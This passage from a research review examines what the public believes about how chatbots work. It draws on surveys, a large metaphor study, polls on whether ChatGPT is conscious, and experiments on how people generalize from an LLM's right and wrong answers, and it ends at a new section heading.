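As that résumé shows, a single clear case from an interview can establish that a belief exists and how it connects to other beliefs. One person cannot see how a zip code could leak because she thinks of her message as a rating. Her case is enough to show that this misunderstanding is possible and to suggest what an explanation would have to correct.

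Interviews and focus groups can't reliably show how common each view is. Even if Zhang and colleagues had drawn their 19 participants at random from all ChatGPT users, finding eight who held the super searcher view would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent, using a standard 95 percent interval. A belief held by 5 percent of users would be missing from about 38 percent of random samples of that size. CNTI's researchers avoided quantitative terms in their report for this reason, and estimates of how common each view is have to come from surveys.

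The samples were not random either. Zhang and colleagues selected mostly weekly or daily users, because people with little experience had said little in the pilot interviews. One person who qualified withdrew over worries about sharing sensitive data, so the study probably under-represents the most cautious users as well as the most casual. The emotional support study took only people who already used a chatbot every week, which excluded anyone who had tried one once and found it useless or upsetting.

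Interviews are also poor evidence of what caused a belief. People can report a moment when they changed their minds, but they may have forgotten what else was happening at the time, and the research itself can influence what they believe. Volpato and colleagues asked participants what a chatbot is after two weeks of having them fill in forms about why they trusted it. Some of the nuance in their answers may have come from filling in the forms.

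## Surveys and collected metaphors: how common each belief is

Surveys can estimate how common each belief is, but a national sample includes many adults who have barely used a chatbot, so it helps to know roughly how many.

### Who counts as a user

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49 percent said yes, up from 33 percent in August 2024. The 2024 survey instead asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. That question would also count people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so if anything the comparison understates the growth.

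*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), from Elon University, gives a higher figure. It reports that 65 percent of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, based on a survey of 1,505 people in May 2026. This is odd, because past-week use is a stricter test than ever having used one. In a survey Ipsos (2026) ran with the research organisation Epoch AI that spring, only about half of the 2,021 respondents had used any AI service in the past week.

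| Survey | What counted as use | Any product | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Ipsos, spring 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | about 50% | 31% | 21% |
| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | Used an LLM in the past week | 65% | 43% | 38% |

Part of the difference between the surveys may come from how people reach each product. Pew and Elon nearly agree about ChatGPT, which people mostly open on purpose, but they are 14 points apart on Gemini, which Google has also built into its search engine. When Ipsos asked its Gemini users how they had reached it, 47 percent said they had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary Google results, and 39 percent said they had gone to the Gemini site or app. Someone who has only read such an answer may say yes to a question about "large language models"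 and no to a question about chatbots. This can't explain the whole difference, since Ipsos and Elon both asked about the past week and still differ by 12 points on ChatGPT. The rest may come from who agreed to take part.

Rainie and Anderson also compare their 65 percent with 52 percent in early 2025. But for the earlier figure, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked whether people ever use an LLM, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

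For research on beliefs about chatbots, how often people use them matters more than whether they have ever used one. In Pew's survey, 34 percent of adults used a chatbot several times a week or more, so when a pollster asks all adults how chatbots work, most answers come from people with little or no regular experience of them.

### Looking it up or predicting words

The most direct question about how a chatbot produces a reply comes from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. The two organisations published the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the answers that the pollsters' report had mostly not discussed. Respondents chose between four accounts of what the AI does when it responds.

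| Answer | Share of adults | Closest picture |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Machine |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | None of the three |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Program |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | None of the three |

On this evidence, the machine picture is the most common belief about where replies come from. The order was the same in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 interviews, where more people described a super searcher than word-by-word prediction, but there were so few interviews that the match could be chance.

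The share of people who hold the program picture depends on which stage of the process the question is about. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 33 percent of respondents said that programmers wrote down rules, and 23 percent said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39 percent chose the accurate answer, that the AI read huge amounts of text. Older respondents leaned towards the programmers' rules, and the youngest were the most likely to answer correctly. Someone could consistently believe both that programmers taught the system to write by rule and that it now looks up its answers, but these totals don't show how many people, if any, believe both.

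None of the four answers allowed for the communicator picture, in which ChatGPT understands questions and wants to help. People who hold this picture still had to pick an answer, so the 45 percent may include some of them.

Mishra treats the 72 percent who did not choose word prediction as wrong. I would be more lenient with some of them. Several chatbots could search the web by August 2025, and a respondent who had seen ChatGPT do so might well have chosen the database as the nearest description. The accurate option also uses the word "guessing", which is unflattering for a system the respondent may have found reliable.

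A bigger problem is that the four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who don't know. Some people in a national sample have presumably never thought about the question, like the interviewees who drew a message going in and a reply coming out with nothing in between. If they have to choose an answer, the pollster will record a belief they didn't hold before they were asked.

We can make a rough estimate of the effect of guessing by assuming that everyone who chose the human writer was guessing, and that guessers spread evenly over the four answers. In that case, 24 percent of the sample guessed, while 39 percent really believed in the database, 22 percent in word prediction and 15 percent in the script. The order stays the same. But real guessers would not spread evenly. They would avoid the human writer, which sounds absurd, and might prefer the database, which sounds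 familiar from other computers. The true share for the database could then be well below 39 percent, but there is no way to tell from these answers how far below.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked adults to name the first technology that came to mind when thinking of AI. Respondents answered in their own words, so no list of options could suggest an answer. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and only 3 percent search engines. The question was about association rather than how AI works, so the 3 percent doesn't contradict the 45 percent. But it does suggest that few people spontaneously think of AI as something that looks up answers.

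The Searchlight poll also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, and 51 percent knew. Another 21 percent thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. The question tests whether people know the term, so it doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. A person can have caught ChatGPT inventing a book without having heard the term. In Pew's 2026 survey, 45 percent of adults who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, and another 30 percent gave it as a minor one, so more people seem to know that chatbots get things wrong than know the term.

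Regular users did no better than anyone else on the question of how replies are produced. Among them, 27 percent chose word prediction and 44 percent chose the database. If these are the 30 percent of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, their margin of error is about six points, so the survey could have missed a modest advantage but not a large one. The lack of a large advantage fits the interviews, where people saw only the finished reply and had little to learn the mechanism from.

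### Eleven thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of answer options by having people write a comparison. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 US adults on the paid-survey platform Prolific answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". This produced 11,790 valid metaphors. The researchers disabled copy and paste and threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own.

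A program sorted the metaphors by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouping metaphors with similar lists. This produced 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they merged a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients and called the result "synthesizer". About a tenth of the metaphors did not fit any group.

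The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent) and a computer (7 percent). Libraries and encyclopedias together made up 5 percent, and teachers, friends and children each made up between 2 and 4 percent. The least common comparison was to a thief, at 0.5 percent.

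Search engines and libraries, the two metaphors closest to looking things up, together account for 14 percent, less than a third of the 45 percent who chose the database in the Searchlight poll. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the metaphor study asked about AI in general and the poll asked how a chatbot responds. A metaphor makes only one comparison, so a person who wrote "Swiss Army knife" may also believe that a chatbot looks up answers in a database. Still, the figure is much smaller than 45 percent when people have to come up with the idea themselves.

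### How a metaphor gets a score

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know how human-like each metaphor made AI sound, and they used a measure called AnthroScore. It works by replacing the word for AI with a pronoun and checking which pronoun fits. Take the metaphor "AI is a teacher":

1. The program removes "AI", which leaves a gap: "___ is a teacher". If a person wrote only "a teacher", the program first adds "AI is".
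2. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, gives a probability for each word that could go there.
3. The program adds the probabilities for "he" and "she", divides by the probability for "it", and takes the logarithm:

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

4. If A is above zero, a human pronoun is more likely than "it", and the metaphor counts as human-like.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.5, "she" 0.2 and "it" 0.1. The ratio of "he" plus "she" to "it" is 7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.9, so the teacher counts as human-like. For "___ is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.6. The ratio is then 0.05 and its logarithm about −3, so the calculator doesn't count as human-like.

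The score depends on how English writers usually refer to teachers and calculators, so it doesn't by itself show what the respondent believes. One person in the library group compared AI to "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". Writers call a librarian "he" or "she", but this respondent sees AI as a machine. Likewise, someone who calls AI a thief is probably accusing the companies that trained it rather than saying it has a motive.

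Cheng and colleagues defend the indirect approach by arguing that people may see a computer as human-like without realising it, and they cite the research on computers as social actors. But Nass and Moon did not count such unthinking responses as anthropomorphism. If they are right, AnthroScore measures a habit of speech rather than the communicator picture.

The program uses a different method to score warmth and competence. It compares each metaphor's meaning with a long list of words that earlier research had rated as warm, cold, competent or incompetent. It then scores the metaphor from −1 to 1 on each trait, based on whether its meaning is closer to the warm or cold words, and to the competent or incompetent ones.

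### What changed between 2023 and 2024

During the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. These are relative changes, so a 34 percent rise would take a share of 20 percent to about 27 percent. The warmth scores all started close to zero, so a small shift produces a large percentage change. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and children became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

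Cheng and colleagues recruited a new sample each month, so their data can't show whether any individual American came to see AI as more human. If the share of human-like metaphors rises from 20 to 27 percent, for example, seven people in every hundred could have switched to a human comparison while nobody switched away. Or 17 could have switched to one and ten switched away, in which case more than a quarter of the people changed. It's also possible that nobody changed, and the people who signed up in 2024 were different from those who signed up in 2023.

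To guard against the last possibility, the researchers checked that each month's sample matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Matched samples can still differ in how much people know about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 percent in summer 2023 to 40 percent in August 2024. Participants may also have associated the word "AI" with different products by the end. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call for research that follows the same people over time, as a few later studies have done.

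Differences between groups are easier to interpret because they don't depend on time. Women, older people and people of colour gave more human-like metaphors than men, younger people and white respondents. People over 38 were more likely to compare chatbots to a friend, and those under 38 were more likely to compare them to a search engine. In the Searchlight poll, older respondents favoured programmers' rules as the explanation for chatbots. An older person can hold both views, since comparing a chatbot to a friend describes what it is like, and the rules explain how it came to be that way.

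### How well metaphors predict trust

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI, and measured how much of the variation in trust they could account for. Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and survey date accounted for 12 percent. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15 percent, and then adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 percent.

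The metaphors and scores are only modest predictors, though the paper's abstract calls them strong. They improve the prediction by three quarters, but from a low base, and 79 percent of the variation is still unexplained. Whether someone compared AI to a library or a brain is a poor guide to how far that person trusts it. The warmth and competence scores account for most of the predictive power, and human-likeness matters less.

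Even that result may be partly circular, because how much someone likes AI will tend to shape both the metaphor they write, such as "a wise old friend" or "shoddy thief", and the trust they report. The warmth score and the trust scale would then measure the same attitude, and neither would explain the other. The order of the questions could also strengthen the link, since everyone wrote the metaphor first and may have wanted their trust ratings to match it.

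### Does ChatGPT have experiences?

The strongest form of the communicator picture is the belief that the chatbot is conscious. In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, and two-thirds attributed some degree of it, according to a statement from the University of Waterloo. People who used ChatGPT more frequently attributed more consciousness to it.

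The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the scale, which ran from 1, for "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. Anyone who chose 2 or more counted as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT, so the figure includes people who think the idea is very unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Participants also read a short description of ChatGPT before answering. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* notes that non-experts don't understand the philosophical concept of consciousness as specialists do.

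Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults the same question in July and August 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. This time 57 percent chose a number above 1. Half of all participants chose 6 or lower, but the average among those who attributed some consciousness works out at about 37, so they were not all just hedging.

Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the drop from 67 to 57 percent reflects different samples rather than a change of mind. In 2024, participants also did a task with attention checks, and the researchers excluded 82 people who failed them. The 2023 survey did not include this task. A person who clicks at random on a scale from 1 to 100 will almost never hit 1, so inattentive people inflate the share who seem to believe in a conscious chatbot. If all 82 had clicked at random, which is an extreme assumption,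 including them would have raised the 2024 figure from 57 to about 64 percent. The apparent decline may therefore have little to do with a change in beliefs. In separate research on how descriptions of chatbots affect people, attributed mental capacities also fell between 2024 and 2025.

Participants believed much more strongly in a chatbot's intelligence than in its feelings. On the same scale, they gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for capacities such as planning, memory and reasoning, and 12 for capacities such as happiness, fear and guilt. By May 2026, 56 percent of the LLM users Rainie and Anderson surveyed thought AI models were smarter than themselves.

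The belief that AI assistants have intentions seems to fall somewhere in between. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 US adults. Of these, 37 percent said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47 percent said that it probably or definitely does not, and 16 percent were not sure. On a scale from 1 to 100 without a "not sure" option, the unsure group would have had to pick a number, and nearly every number counts as belief.

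### Which comes first, use or belief?

Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint, in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that she had expected frequent users to attribute less consciousness to ChatGPT because she thought people came to see things they used every day as tools. The 2023 survey found that frequent users attributed more. Fluent conversation may gradually persuade people that ChatGPT has a mind, or people who already suspect it has one may find it more interesting to talk to and so use it more. Both would produce the same correlation in a single survey. Loneliness could also contribute to both usage and belief. According to the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, lonely people should be readier to see a mind in a machine, and they may also have more reason to chat with one.

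In the 2024 survey, how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT had no detectable relation to how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. But people who used "social AI", meaning apps such as Replika and Character AI that offer a companion or a character to talk to, tended to rate ChatGPT as more conscious. They may form a belief in the companion app, where the chatbot presents itself as a person, and carry it over to ChatGPT. However, most participants had never used social AI, and those who choose to use it were probably unusual before they started. I find this second explanation at least as plausible, and the survey gives no way to choose between them.

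Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who hold such beliefs are more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only 62 percent of the time. Participants switched in 58 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Those who rated it as more conscious were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general, but they did not switch more often and, if anything, switched slightly less. Cheng and colleagues measured only stated trust, so the link they found between warm metaphors and trust may not extend to whether people accept an answer.

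## Experiments on how people generalize from one answer to the next

A person who has just watched a chatbot solve a physics problem may wonder whether to ask it about their taxes, and they have to guess from what they have seen. Several research groups have studied such guesses with prediction tests. These guesses affect how people use chatbots, because people tend to hand over the tasks they expect to go well.

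### Before and after one answer

The rule behind such guesses is what Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the human generalization function. They measured it in three steps. A participant read a question, x, and estimated the chance that an LLM would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the LLM had answered a different question, x′, and could revise the first estimate. The change in belief is

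Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f),

where f is the model, b(x | f) is the belief before seeing the answer to x′ (the prior), and b(x | x′, f) is the belief afterwards (the posterior). If someone starts at 70 percent, sees a mistake on x′ and drops to 50 percent, Δ is −20 points.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgments through Prolific, 15 from each participant. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of LLMs, one covering school and professional subjects and the other made up of puzzles chosen to be hard for LLMs. The survey didn't name any LLM, so participants were judging LLMs in general.

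In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants usually did not change their estimates. This is reasonable when the questions have nothing in common, such as one about a television sitcom and one in basic arithmetic. But unchanged beliefs reveal little about how people generalize, so in later rounds the researchers used a program to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs and showed participants more of those.

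The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers trained it on the survey answers and tested it on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81 percent of the time. A simpler program, given only whether the LLM had answered x′ correctly, did so 60 percent of the time. People therefore seem to share a way of generalizing that depends on what the questions are about.

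Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. When the researchers ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, the predicted chance that a person would revise their belief averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The difference between these figures is more informative than their size. Both are probably too high for ordinary pairs, since the training data contained extra pairs that change beliefs.

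One explanation for the difference is that people expect an LLM to get easy questions right. In one of the paper's examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's beliefs about whether the LLM could answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. Some participants explained their estimates, and one wrote that the LLM "had a problem with an easy question". Other comments fit the machine picture. One person thought the LLM "has a database of regular and already answered questions", and another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". The researchers did not measure what each participant believed an LLM to be, so the comments can't show whether people with the machine picture generalize differently from other people.

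*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. If so, one answer should affect people's beliefs about almost all of the AI's abilities, but Vafa and colleagues found that it usually doesn't affect beliefs about other questions. The two findings are compatible if people start out with a similar opinion of an AI across many subjects and one answer is too little to change it. Someone who already expects an LLM to be good at both chemistry and literature learns little from one correct answer in chemistry.

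### How a more capable model can earn a worse record

A better model can be less useful if people generalize too widely from its answers. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that can both answer every arithmetic question. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. After trying Model A, the user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic and gives it only the ten arithmetic questions. After trying Model B, the user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all 30.

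| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 10 | 20 |
| Questions the user gives it | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 |
| Share right | 100% | 67% |

Model B can answer everything Model A can, and more, but it has the worse record because the user trusted it with questions it couldn't answer correctly. A user who knew about this gap in its abilities would have asked it 20 questions and received right answers to all of them.

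Whether the user is worse off with Model B depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses α points, Model A scores 10 and Model B scores 20 − 10α. The two scores are equal when α is 1, and Model B scores zero when α is 2. A wrong answer matters little in a pub quiz, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good.

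### Scoring expectations against performance

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the performance of eight LLMs, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored each expectation with the formula

ℓ = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. If the answer is right, the score is simply b, so confidence earns points. If the answer is wrong, the score is α(1 − b), so doubt earns points. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

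The value of α also determines how sure a cautious user should be before relying on the model. Using it is worthwhile when the expected gain, b, is at least as large as the expected loss, α(1 − b), or b ≥ α/(1 + α). If right and wrong answers matter equally, α is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. A threshold of 99 percent corresponds to an α of 99.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
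|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of all eight models at the 50 percent threshold but worst at 99 percent. The ranking reverses because, with α at 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people's estimated confidence in it on those questions averaged about 62 percent.

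For Alpaca, the corresponding figure is about 61 percent, so the best and worst models differ very little at the 99 percent threshold, and the table gives no margins of error. GPT-4's lead at 50 percent is much larger. The results are better evidence that people were overconfident about all eight models' mistakes than that GPT-4 was especially misleading.

The researchers also had to estimate the beliefs in this comparison, using BERT's model of the survey data to predict what people would have believed after seeing one of GPT-4's answers, given whether it was right. Nobody actually saw an answer from GPT-4 and predicted its next one. The survey named no LLM, so the estimates couldn't account for GPT-4's reputation. An LLM that is right more often supplies more right answers to generalize from, which raises people's estimated confidence in it on all related questions, including those it fails.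 The overconfidence at high thresholds is partly a result of this method, although a real user who saw mostly right answers might well reason the same way.

Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about calculating savings and consumption in economics, but failed a line of basic arithmetic. It also tracked which positions football players had swapped, but failed an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

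All eight models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. The survey also measured how people generalized at one point in time, and Vafa and colleagues expect that this may change as people come to know LLMs better. Participants saw only one answer at a time, while a regular user sees hundreds.

### Judging a chatbot by what people find hard

In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which. On high school chemistry and logic questions, participants' predictions were more accurate when the answers came from people. Since participants did not know the source, they can't have applied one rule to people and another to AI systems, so whatever rule they used worked better for people.

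Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that the rule comes from how we judge people. They call this human projection, and it has two parts. The first is that we think performance within a subject depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Suppose a strong student gets 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 75 percent and 10 percent. A mistake on an easy question is then five times as likely to come from the weak student (25 percent against 5), but a mistake on a hard question is only about twice as likely to (90 percent against 40). For students, then, a mistake is stronger evidence of low ability when the question is easy, and by the same reasoning a correct answer is stronger evidence of high ability when the question is hard.

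The second part is that people apply human difficulty to AI. In the model Dreyfuss and Raux use, the difficulty that someone assigns to a question for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection. If the two difficulties differ, a person with a high λ will draw the wrong conclusions from an AI's successes and failures.

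To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test in August 2023. It got 82 percent right, and it missed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. In December 2023, 911 participants tried ten of the questions themselves and estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering each one correctly, while another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person.

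Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90 percent on the easiest questions to 65 percent on the hardest, while those for a random person fell from 85 to 30 percent. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, very close to the actual figure, but people overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Asking people only how good ChatGPT is at mathematics would not have revealed these errors.

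These first estimates were wrong but sensible, because participants could not have known that ChatGPT's mistakes were spread so evenly. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute projection to limited information rather than to a simple bias. Participants' responses to new evidence support the researchers' account more directly. Participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on either an easy or a hard question, then revised their estimate for another hard one. The fitted slopes imply that success on a hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy question lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both differences are in the predicted direction, though the second is modest.

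The result refines the finding that wrong answers have more influence by showing that how much a mistake matters depends on whether a person would have made it.

### Sixty decisions with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people correct these beliefs when they get plenty of feedback. In August 2024, participants chose whether a random human or an AI would answer each of 60 mathematics problems, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Humans got 78 percent right on the half that were easy for them and 23 percent on the hard half, while the AI got 66 percent on each half. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

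Someone who projects completely cannot settle on that policy. If they see the AI beat humans on the hard problems, they will conclude that it is more able and expect it to win on the easy ones too. The theory therefore predicts all-or-nothing decisions.

Participants learned about the AI either as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, or as a black box with no human features. At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI both easy and hard problems, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black-box group. The black-box group's beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard problems ended up uncorrelated, as would be expected if people had stopped treating ability as a single quantity. This is some of the more direct evidence that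 how people picture an AI affects how they generalize about it.

The evidence is still limited. These figures come from the second of two samples, which had 117 people. In the first, which had 309, the black box also reduced all-or-nothing use of the AI but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so for the second sample they labelled the two sets of problems "grade school" and "high school".

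Even with Morgan, more than half of the second sample found the best policy, which could not have happened if projection were complete. Most people learned where this AI was weak from sixty marked answers, sorted by colour into two kinds. Some participants may not have thought the best policy worth the trouble, because with ten problems of each kind it yields 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. Unlike these participants, ordinary chatbot users have no labels on their questions and often never find out whether an answer was right.

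### Parents and the wrong answer about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a more realistic test with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored set of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

In July and August 2024, 905 current or expecting parents read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were helpful and the last two useless. The researchers had used other parents' ratings to pair useless answers that were equally unhelpful but differed in how understandable the error was. In a more understandable error, a user asked which car seat brand to buy and Dewey advised where in the car to install the seat. In a less understandable one, Dewey answered a question about car seats by discussing baby food brands.

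Parents who saw the strange errors lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy 80 percent more than parents who saw the understandable errors. Afterwards, 39 percent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second had used Dewey. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

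Dreyfuss and Raux consider the extra loss of confidence a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and its matching process doesn't measure similarity as people do. The experiment clearly shows that parents reacted to the strangeness of an error and not only to its uselessness, but it is less clear that they were wrong to. The researchers did not compare chatbots that make strange errors with chatbots that make understandable ones, so they can't say whether strangeness is a sign of lower quality in general. There is also a reason to lose more confidence after a near miss, because a parent may mistake it for help but will notice at once that an answer about baby food is useless.

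These were ordinary misunderstandings in fluent English, much milder than the nonsensical replies that other researchers have staged.

### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments learned whether ChatGPT's answers to the mathematics problems were correct. Outside the experiments, users usually have to judge that for themselves, and if they mistake a wrong answer for a right one, they will become more confident in the chatbot when they should become less confident.

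In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell when an LLM's answer is right. In their two main experiments, 301 US participants each read 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

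The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. Ordinary chatbots don't display these numbers. For each, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect judgment would give 1.

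With the models' normal explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

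People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's judgments were more accurate. The researchers made this selection from answers participants had already given, so it only simulates a chatbot that expresses doubt at the right times, and no participant used one.

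Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, 82 percent of their own answers matched the LLM's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the LLM on the same questions. Someone who knows the subject would presumably do better. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across a range of model confidence, so the LLMs were right only about half to two-thirds of the time. People may find it even harder to stay alert to mistakes when a chatbot is usually right.

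### When people can predict an algorithm

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found that complexity doesn't stop people from predicting what an algorithm will do, which suggests it isn't what makes LLMs hard to predict. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm, and then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher.

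People predicted well when they were familiar with the concept behind the ranking (availability), the concept was a single idea rather than several combined (compactness), and the algorithm applied it as they would (alignment). Some of the algorithms that met all three conditions used LLMs. When any condition was not met, predictions were close to random, even for an algorithm that simply counted certain words.

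The same conditions help to explain the mathematics experiment. Difficulty is a single, familiar concept, so people naturally used it to predict ChatGPT's performance. The third condition failed because the problems that were difficult for people were not the ones that were difficult for ChatGPT. The comparison is limited because ranking posts by a concept is a different task from answering questions correctly, and a feed has no conversation to judge by. But it suggests that people could predict a chatbot's mistakes if the mistakes followed a concept they recognised.

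Current models make far fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are hard to anticipate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt. So in about one family in seven, a model that could answer a question also got that question or a close variant wrong at least once.

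Those failures aren't a fair sample of everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it in early trials and a failure would seem absurd in such a capable system. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73 percent of the mistakes. A person who mostly asks a chatbot to edit emails may rarely see such mistakes.

The safest-looking generalization from a single answer is that a model that gets one question right will also get a nearly identical one right. This is now usually true of the best models. It is less reliable with weaker models, the worst of which got every attempt right in fewer than one in five families of nearly identical questions. Kelly and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results can't show whether users of current chatbots have come to expect such lapses.

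## Experiments that change how a chatbot is described or how it talks

People also form beliefs about chatbots from what others tell them and from how a chatbot talks. Experiments can separate these influences from other differences between people, such as age or how often they use ChatGPT, more easily than surveys can, because researchers randomly assign the description or conversation style each person gets.

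### Machines, tools and companions

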